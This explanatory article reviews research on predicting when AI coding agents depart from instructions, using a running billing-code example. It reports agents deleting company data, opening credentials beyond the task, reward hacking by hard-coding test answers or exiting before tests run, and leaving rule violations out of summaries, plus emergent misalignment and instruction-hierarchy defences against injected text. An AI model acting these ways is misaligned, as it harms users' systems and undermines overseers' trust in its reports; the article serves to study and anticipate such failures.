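# Predicting when an AI agent will depart from its instructions, and designing software work around the uncertainty

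## What it means to predict an agent's behaviour

In software engineering, an AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until the job is done. Engineers now give agents whole tasks, from fixing a bug to moving a database. How they expect an agent to carry out a task affects how much access they give it and how closely they review its work.

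An agent sometimes does something other than what the user asked. It may edit a file that the user wanted left alone, or do real damage, as when an agent deleted company data at the software firm PocketOS. A *deviation* is any action that breaks an instruction or goes beyond what the user authorised, whatever its cause. A *working model* is an engineer's practical theory of what an agent will do in a given situation.

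### The loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file. The ordinary software around it, the *harness*, supplies its prompt and tools and carries out its actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working folder and permissions, and finally the user's request.
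2. The model reads the prompt as tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces new tokens. These form either a message to the user or a tool call, for instance a request to run `ls` and report the output.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Control then returns to the user.

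Two parts of that prompt matter especially for prediction. The *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's request. A *rules file* is a text file in the code repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for agents working there. The harness inserts it into the prompt automatically.

An agent can depart from its instructions at any step of a run, and a run can have many steps. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) represents a run as a sequence of steps (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, where t is the model's stated reasoning, a the action and r the result. The paper's 120 runs of three earlier agents contained 2,822 steps, about 23 per run. Bolin mentions that a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

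Codex also keeps no state on the server between calls. The harness resends the whole history each time, so the model has only that text and what it learned in training to go on. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount it can process in one call, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. This step is called compaction. Part of the substitute is encrypted, so a user cannot read that part to check whether a particular instruction survived.

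### Why the same request can end differently

The first reason is sampling. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software around it often draws from the likelier ones instead of always taking the top one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains this in a 2026 guide to why AI systems surprise people. Sampling may change only the wording in a chat, but in an agent it can change the next action. One run might open the failing test first while another searches the logs. Each result goes into that run's prompt, so ten steps later the two runs are working from quite different text.

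Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured something close to this. They gave two models a case to reason about, sampled five separate stretches of reasoning, and asked for a probability several times after each one. The request and model stayed the same throughout, so all the variation came from sampling, and about half of it came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The models made single judgements without tools, whereas an agent's work has many more points at which runs can diverge.

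The second reason is context, much of which the user cannot see. For *Same Model, Different Results* (2025), the software consultant Hodgson intercepted the traffic between the coding agent Claude Code and its model. He found reminders to keep a to-do list, to leave alone a change the user had made, and to consider whether a file was malware. The harness had added these to the conversation without showing them on screen. Hodgson cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where two measures, one of them the malware reminder, raised the refusal rate in some malicious-use scenarios from about 52% to about 96%. Experience with a model in one harness is therefore an uncertain guide to how the same model will behave in another.

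An update can also make last month's working model of an agent out of date, even if the person relying on it has changed nothing. CSET notes that changes to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 made it more sycophantic until OpenAI rolled the model back, and that in April 2026 two training processes combined to give GPT models an odd fixation on goblins.

### Theory of mind and the intentional stance

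Engineers sometimes say they have a "theory of mind" for an agent. The phrase comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas and then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

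Premack and Woodruff saw that this result alone could not establish their claim, because Sarah might have been picking what she would do in the actor's place. They called this alternative "empathy" and proposed a test for it. If the prediction stays the same whoever the actor is, it is empathy. The same distinction applies to engineers' predictions about agents. Someone who expects an agent to leave the production database alone because no sensible colleague would touch it is predicting a colleague's behaviour. A theory of the agent would have to include what this agent has in its context and how it has behaved before.

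Engineers use "theory of mind" loosely to mean a person's model of the machine. Researchers also use the term when the machine models the person. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent paired with a second agent that models the user's goals and preferences.

The engineer is taking what philosophers call the *intentional stance*. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one works out the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on knowing what each part is for and assumes that it works. From the intentional stance, one ascribes information and goals to the machine and asks what the most rational move would be. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives steps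 for applying the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

In 1971 Dennett treated this as a pragmatic choice. The prediction is the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or of its information store, and neither wording implies anything about consciousness. By 1981 he was defending a stronger thesis, that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. An engineer needs only the weaker, 1971 version, which leaves open whether a language model has a mind.

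Does the stance work on language models? The main experiment in Smolin and Wilder bears on this directly. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, forecasting the results of social science experiments) and put 16 differently worded questions about each case to a range of models. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed link was

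log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ above zero.

The restriction is important because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in one number. Here a stronger belief may only push a decision one way. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is fairly good evidence that it is useful to ask what a strong model believes, and what follows from that, when it faces a single decision. Smolin and Wilder did not test whether this stays useful over a long run with tools, and they leave other kinds of task to future work.

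Some writers think the whole habit is a mistake. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively assume anything that converses with them has a mind, that language models contain no beliefs or feelings, and that the illusion is dangerous. This objection doesn't apply to the 1971 version, which makes no claim about what is inside the system. It does apply to an engineer who goes from thinking "it acts as if it wants the tests to pass" to thinking "it cares about my project".

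*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often helpful, but notes that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. This makes prediction harder. A colleague who knows that a database is live will go on knowing it, whereas one stray comment in a file might be enough to change the belief that best explains an agent's actions.

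*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that developers see coding agents as both tool and partner, and lean towards "partner" when they feel less expert than the agent. Two people may therefore hold different working models of the same agent because of how expert each feels, even if the agent behaves the same way for both.

Dennett called intentional predictions "precarious". They fail when the predictor is wrong about the machine's goals or information, and also when the machine has design flaws that reasoning about rational moves would not reveal. Engineers can partly make up for this by switching to the design stance. For example, they can predict that an agent will stop following an instruction from early in a session after compaction, without any view about what the agent wants.

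### Five kinds of deviation

Suppose a company's billing code has a rules file with two lines: "Use UTC for stored dates" and "Never edit the migrations folder" (migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database). A user asks an agent to fix a failing test for invoice dates. The agent can go wrong in at least five ways.

An agent can *misunderstand an instruction*. For example, it might also convert the dates printed on customers' invoices to UTC when the rule covered only stored dates. Zhou and colleagues observe that coding agents still struggle to infer intent when instructions leave a lot out.

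An agent can *lose track of an instruction*. If told to leave the migrations folder alone, it might do so for forty steps and then edit a script in it. Hodgson describes how models lose track of the overall plan in complex tasks and attend less to material in the middle of a long context, which is why Claude Code repeatedly adds the to-do list to the end of the context.

An agent can *resolve a conflict between instructions the wrong way*. Suppose the operator's system prompt requires approval before the agent installs a package, but the user writes "don't stop to ask me anything", and the agent installs a new date library without asking. OpenAI's interface ranks messages by role, with system first, then developer, user and assistant, so the agent should have followed the operator's instruction. The ranking does not settle conflicts between a user's standing instructions and the request itself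 in Codex, which enters both under the "user" role.

An agent can *do more than the user asked*. For example, it might repair the date function and then delete three other tests that look obsolete. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls such actions "overeager" and treats them as a problem of authorisation, separate from lack of ability. In an example from *SNARE* (2026), all four agents tested were asked only to migrate a database, but they also opened a file of credentials. It is not always clear whether an action goes beyond the request. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguishes between requested work, necessary side effects, expansions of scope and destructive shortcuts. It allows more latitude when the request is vague, such as "fix the build", than when it is precise.

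The agent can also *pass the check without doing the task*, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it could make the date function return the exact date the test expects, so that the test passes while real invoices stay wrong. Learning systems did this well before agents existed. CSET describes a medical model that evaluated chest X-rays using the hospital's watermark instead of the patient's anatomy.

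One action may fit several of these descriptions. An edit in the migrations folder could come from a misreading, a lapse or a conflict, and the run's log may not show which. The right remedy still depends on the cause, since clearer wording might fix a misreading but would do little for a rule that has dropped out of the context.

### Can it happen, how often, and in which run

"The agent is unpredictable" can mean three different things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

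It is easiest to show that a deviation can happen, because a single well-documented case is enough. Clean runs cannot rule it out, however many there are, because the next run may sample different tokens or include a file that no earlier run contained.

How often an agent departs from its instructions depends on the model and the circumstances. A model's *propensity* for a kind of action is how readily it takes that action in given circumstances, as distinct from whether it is able to. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent had authority to do. The rate of overeager actions was 0.0% with that statement and 17.1% without it, so the rate in either setting would have been a poor forecast for the other.

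A rare deviation also becomes more likely to occur at least once as the number of runs grows. If it has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a team that starts a hundred runs has about a 63% chance of at least one deviation.

Predicting which run will go wrong is much harder than predicting how often runs go wrong. An engineer may know that exactly one run in a hundred goes wrong and still not know whether this afternoon's run will. Part of what determines the outcome doesn't exist when the run starts, because the model hasn't yet sampled its reasoning and the tools haven't returned their results. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a model's answers after a given stretch of reasoning generally predicted its other answers after that same stretch better than answers after a different stretch did,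 sometimes by a wide margin. Someone watching a run therefore has information that nobody had at the start, though by then the agent may already have acted.

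## Theories of why models depart from instructions

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why models depart from instructions. Even when engineers can't predict which run will go wrong, the cause affects which deviation they should expect and which remedy might work. The explanations are easiest to compare using a single case.

The rules file for the billing code might also say "Never edit the tests." A user asks the agent to get every test passing, but one test expects an invoice dated 31 January to fall due on 30 February. No correct program can return that date, so the agent should leave the test alone and tell the user the test is wrong. It could instead correct the date in the test, delete the test, or add a line of code that returns "30 February" for that one invoice. Adding that line would follow the rule literally but make the program worse.

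### Unlikely text

In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this shapes everything the model does afterwards. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, when the task is common and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely text. They expected this to hold even for tasks that don't involve probability.

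"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers, which are decoded by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times less common on the internet. Given a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is a fluent English sentence, as one would expect if errors drift towards likely text.

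Those figures are now out of date. *Reasoning models* are trained further to write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The gap between common and rare tasks had largely closed. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. On ciphers, though, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Current models are much stronger than o1, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often they err, but o1 was still more accurate on likely messages even after a large change in training.

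Later work found that models similarly depart from stated conditions. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-32B fell back on the familiar solution when a condition of a famous puzzle was changed. The paper argues that models override such conditions even when they have understood them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models problems with contrary-to-fact rules, such as a changed order of arithmetic operations, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. A model may well have the ability to solve such problems but fail to use it. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models did poorly by default on sums in unusual number bases, but forcing them to reason in a more self-correcting style, for example by starting the response with "Okay", improved performance by up to 60%.

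Programmers who find an impossible date in a test usually correct the test, and the training data presumably contains many such corrections. Under this theory, the billing agent will also correct the test, and do so openly, because that is the usual next step. A rule against a routine action should therefore be harder for an agent to follow than a rule against a rare one.

### Rewards for passing checks

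After pre-training, developers adjust the model in *post-training*. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. CSET explains that the training goal defines what counts as good performance. For code, the goal is often that the tests pass. If a trick scores as well as a real fix, training makes both more likely.

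*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned, while training on coding tasks, to end the program before all the tests had run, because a flaw in the scoring counted that as success. This is better evidence than a single odd run after deployment, since the researchers could see both the flaw and the habit it produced.

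In this account, training has made certain actions more likely in certain situations, whether or not the agent wants a high score. The account predicts that deviations will be competent and repeatable, and that they will cluster where a check exists and passing it honestly is difficult or impossible. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, deliberately creates that situation.

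The billing agent's most likely shortcut depends on what earned reward in training. If the scoring program restored the original test files before running them, editing a test would have gained nothing, but writing special code for one invoice would have worked. The agent would then hard-code "30 February" for that invoice and leave the test alone. If the scoring program accepted edited tests, the agent might edit the test instead. Outsiders rarely know which of these shortcuts a developer's scoring program allowed, so they can't predict which one the agent will take.

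### Priority among instructions

The harness labels each message with a role, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so it has to learn in training that a system prompt outranks a user and that a user outranks a comment in a file. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) argued that models often gave text from untrusted sources the same priority as the operator's instructions. The OpenAI team generated examples in which lower-ranked instructions either fit or conflicted with higher-ranked ones, and trained GPT-3.5 to ignore the conflicting ones. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including kinds that were not in the training data.

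That is still a learned tendency, and it can fail on ordinary conflicts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave six models system prompts and user messages with conflicting demands about simple formatting. The models did not reliably follow the system prompt, and they favoured certain kinds of demand in either place. The order of instructions within a message raises a similar problem. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that run against training habits, includes prompts that change or cancel their earlier instructions.

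In the billing case, "never edit the tests" conflicts with "get every test passing" if the agent treats the request as something it must achieve. The two instructions have the same rank in Codex, so the agent can't use rank to decide between them. If it favours the request, it will edit the test and probably say so in its final message, since it understood the user to be asking for the edit. If this account is right, the agent will edit the test less often when the operator moves "never edit the tests" into the system prompt.

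### A character from the training data

To predict the text of a novel or an argument on a web forum, a model needs some grasp of what the people in it believe and want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, build on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training gives a model a large repertoire of characters, real and fictional, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, "the Assistant". To predict the effect of training a model on a particular response to a request, they ask what sort of character would respond that way, because the training makes the Assistant more like that character.

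The best evidence is a result called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests, and the models later expressed a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the harmful statements disappeared, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who slips security holes into someone's work is probably malicious or careless, while one who writes them on request is just being helpful.

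Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity inside the network controlling the misaligned behaviour. Misbehaviour increased when the researchers strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Because the researchers intervened on the pattern, this is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the model's behaviour and a villain's.

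The Assistant character may not explain all of a model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user's message set out two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to continue the user's text, wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while the pre-trained version generally gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to have affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues also accept that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a human character, as it did in chess programs that learned without human games. They expect that more post-training could weaken their account, though they had not noticed this during 2025.

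A character who is a conscientious engineer would report the problem with 30 February. But characters can also behave badly under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. An agent that has failed the same test twenty times may therefore act differently from one that is seeing it for the first time. An edit that breaks a rule also becomes part of the text that the model continues, and a character who has broken one rule is more likely to break another or to leave the first violation out of the summary. If the character is enough like a person, theories of why people obey rules, such as deterrence and legitimacy, might also apply to it.

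### Incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failures have any consistent direction at all. Suppose an agent attempts one task many times. *Bias* is the error in its average behaviour, the mistake it makes again and again. *Variance* is the scatter of individual runs around that average. The two add up:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. At 0 the agent always makes the same mistake, and at 1 all of its error comes from inconsistency.

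For coding, they ran each model 30 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and recorded which unit tests passed. If a test passes in a fraction p of the runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Suppose agent A always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, while agent B passes each test in half of its runs. Both have an average error of 0.5. A has no variance, so its incoherence is 0, and one can predict which test it will fail. B has a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5, and one can't predict which tests it will fail in a given run.

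*Reasoning length* gave the clearest result. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

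The effect of *model size* on consistency depends on *task difficulty*. On easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the minimum of a function step by step. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

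Averaging the answers from several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs, as expected in theory. This works for multiple-choice questions but is of little use once an agent has deleted something.

The claims about model size drew sharp criticism. In a LessWrong post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. RobertM also objects to the measure, because a ratio can be high when errors are very rare, and because a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The arithmetic supports the first objection, since a test that fails in only 3 runs out of 30 has an incoherence of 0.9. One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise,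 and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the work implied for alignment. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship with model size inconsistent.

The finding about length has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. A second LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. If so, the result reflects the questions more than the models. Long runs would be harder to predict either way, so the cause matters less for prediction than it might seem. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes that the measure combines mechanisms that need different fixes.

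A bigger limitation is that a model can fail a unit test without departing from its instructions. The closest the experiments came to measuring such departures was a set of questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Open-ended answers to these questions also varied more when models reasoned for longer. It is reasonable to guess that rule-breaking follows the same pattern, but the experiments did not test this.

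The work is not evidence against the reward account either. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: a model's failure to meet its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. They believed their tasks had no meaningful gap between the objective and the developers' intent. Where such a gap exists, they worry it will come to make up most of the error as models improve at everything else.

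If the incoherence account is right, thirty runs of the billing task would end in several ways. The agent would edit the test in some runs, delete it in a few, add the special code in others, and stop and report the problem in the rest.

### Telling the accounts apart

| Account | What the billing agent does | What to change | Result that would favour the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely text | Corrects the date in the test | Forbid a routine action in one version and a rare one in another, each equally useful for the task | The agent breaks the rule against the routine action more often |
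| Rewards for checks | Returns "30 February" for one invoice | Put the impossible date in a written example, with no test to run | The special code disappears |
| Priority | Edits the test and mentions it | Move the rule to the system prompt, word for word | The agent edits less often |
| Character | Reports the fault, or cuts corners after many failures | Fill the repository with signs of careless colleagues | Edits increase along with other careless acts |
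| Incoherence | Differs from run to run | Repeat the task from the same starting point | Actions scatter, and scatter more in longer runs |

A single log is seldom enough to tell which theory is right. If an agent edits a test, the text account and the priority account explain it equally well, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence because it is more text from the same model. In experiments, moving a rule into the system prompt also moves it earlier in the context, so a fair experiment would vary position separately from message role.

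More than one of these accounts can be true at once. Marks and colleagues discuss a possibility they call the router, in which post-training teaches a model to select whichever character earns the most reward. The agent would then behave like a recognisable person at each moment, but the reward would determine which person. Sampling adds some randomness under any of these accounts, so varied outcomes alone do not rule out a systematic cause.

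None of the five theories predicts how often a model will depart from its instructions. Each predicts a direction, such as fewer edits when the rule moves to the system prompt, but not whether the rate will fall from 40% to 30% or from 2% to nearly zero. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted that unlikely messages would be harder to decode, but they needed the experiment to find that accuracy was 51% for likely messages and 13% for unlikely ones, and o1 showed the same trend with quite different figures. Incoherence describes what errors look like, but not how often they occur.

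The accounts also cannot predict when an agent will fail. Under the character account, an agent may cut corners after repeated failures, but this could happen on the fourth attempt or the fortieth. Theory is more useful for choosing which circumstances to test, since there are far too many to test them all.

### Do human-like explanations mislead?

An article that O'Reilly republished from Medium argues against treating models as people. People leave things unsaid with a colleague, such as which folders are off limits, and a model may not fill the gap. The writer used to say "you" to coding tools, as if to a junior developer, and got angry when they failed to understand. A friend's model once named a stranger as a new file's author, having reproduced the line from public code. The article recommends thinking of the model as "a compiler for instructions" (a compiler is a program that translates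 code mechanically).

McCoy and colleagues raised a broader version of this worry in 2023, arguing that tests designed for people reveal the abilities models share with people but can miss weaknesses people don't have. A person who can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 can also decode one with a shift of 12, so reasoning from human ability would have led to the wrong prediction that GPT-4 could too.

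The compiler comparison has problems too. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same code and rejects what it can't parse, whereas an agent may act differently each time and often goes ahead with an unclear request. The article also attributes failures to missing context, but missing context can't explain the billing case, where the rule is short and explicit.

Marks and colleagues reply that reasoning about a model in human terms often predicts its behavior well, if the reasoning is applied to the Assistant and not to the network that produces it. Their best example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code unasked also becomes hostile in other contexts. Someone who asks what kind of person would write such code is more likely to predict this than someone who thinks of the model as a pattern-matcher and so expects more insecure code. They are also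 more likely to guess that the hostility won't appear if the training examples explicitly request insecure code.

This advantage is real but easy to overstate. The original result surprised people, and much of the argument fits the theory to findings that already existed. Marks and colleagues don't count how often human-like predictions do better than mechanical ones. They also attribute some very unhuman mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the network's limited ability to play its character, much as a novelist who knows no physics will write a physicist who gets physics wrong. That explanation is plausible, but it could cover almost any odd behaviour, which makes the theory hard to refute.

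The distinction between what the character intends and what the network can carry out is still useful. Reasoning about the agent as if it were a person is better for predicting what it will attempt, while knowledge of how the network works is better for predicting how the attempt may go wrong. For the billing agent, an engineer would ask what a conscientious programmer would do about 30 February, and whether the rule about tests will still be in the context when the agent needs it.

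## How well people, and models themselves, predict what a model will do

Engineers can use theory to predict how an agent is likely to depart from its instructions, but not how often, so most of them learn what an agent will do by using it and generalising. They may have little choice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data might be unable to predict how it would respond in different situations. Most experiments on how well people generalise use questions with a right answer, which are simpler than an agent's work.

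### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude about a language model from one of its answers. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its response to a different question and could revise the estimate. They call the step from the observed answer to the revised estimate the *human generalization function*, written b(x | x′, f), which is the belief that model f will answer question x correctly, given its answer to question x′.

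The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and the survey named no particular model. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They drew most of the later questions from the pairs it picked, retrained it, and repeated this over seven stages, collecting 18,972 examples in total.

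People's revisions followed a pattern that BERT could partly predict. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

A model's success on one task could mislead people about how it would do on another. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then got wrong. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

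A better model can make this problem worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable calculus problems may trust it with any math question, including single-variable calculus, while giving the first model only arithmetic. The user then gets more wrong answers from the better model.

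To look for this effect in real models, they scored each answer as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that the answer would be right. Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much more the wrong answers count. It corresponds to someone who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%.

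At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At 99% the order reversed, but only by a small margin, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. At that threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people felt about wrong answers. On that reading, people were a little over 60% confident in wrong answers from any of the models, and only a percentage point or two more confident in GPT-4's. The calculation also used BERT's estimates of what people would think. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can misjudge a capable model, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the misjudgement does.

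The study is also dated, because all eight models are far behind current ones. Each participant judged from only one answer. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they understood language models better, and recommended collecting new examples over time.

### Expecting the machine to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalise this way because they assume whatever is hard for a person is hard for the machine. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had failed it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. For each extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about 0.32 points, compared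 with 0.65 for participants predicting another person. So participants gave human difficulty less weight when predicting ChatGPT, though they should have ignored it.

This account also helps explain why most pairs in the earlier survey changed nobody's mind. People expect skill at maths to go with skill at physics, but not with skill at literature.

In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned the result each time. People were better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI was much better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box". Each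 group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The result still gives some support to the advice to think of a model as a compiler, at least for predicting whether it will get the answer right.

Strange mistakes put people off more than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person could have misread the question that way. An answer about baby food is just as useless and much odder. Only 39% of parents who saw the odder kind of error chose a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the more ordinary kind, although the chatbot was accurate overall. An engineer who stops using an agent after one absurd mistake may likewise be judging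 its overall reliability by that mistake.

More recently, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people's beliefs about an AI system change with experience. They had 240 people work on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with what appeared to be one AI system, whose outputs were scripted to fix its accuracy on each task. They then compared how much participants' beliefs changed with how much they should have changed under Bayes' rule, given the evidence.

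People adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. For example, suppose someone thinks an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in eight of ten trials. After five failures in a row, their estimate should fall to 8 out of 15, or 53%. Someone who adjusts half as far would still be at about 67%.

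They also carried beliefs from one task into the next. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident began the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational behaviour, since the system's accuracy could differ between tasks. That seems a bit strict, because a system that is good at one task is often good at another. But according to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Someone who has watched an agent write good tests for a month might trust it too much with its first database migration.

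The way a model presents its answers also affects how much people trust them. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments led by Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of model answers. Steyvers distinguishes the *calibration gap*, which is the difference between what a model can answer correctly and what people think it can, from the *discrimination gap*, which is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed both gaps. A long, assured summary at the end of an agent's run could plausibly raise a reviewer's confidence in the same way, though the experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

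None of these experiments tested predictions of whether an agent would follow a rule, which it can break and still complete the task. The 2026 experiment is closest to engineers' situation because its participants learned from repeated use, but they accepted or rejected one output at a time. People who watch long runs may learn faster because they see more, or slower because they can't tell which of two hundred steps to learn from.

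### What engineers say they do

Engineers who use agents every day describe ways of predicting an agent's behavior that take more time than a survey allows. Their accounts are anecdotal, since they haven't counted how often their predictions came true.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, talks with two Anthropic employees, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, about how to predict what a model will do. Willison said he no longer closely reviews a simple web endpoint when Claude Opus 4.8 writes it, because he knows it will be right. When Anthropic released Fable, he didn't know how to build up the same trust quickly. Wu replied that her team reruns all its tests on each new model before switching to it. She said they still aren't completely confident that any given change to the system prompt is an improvement.

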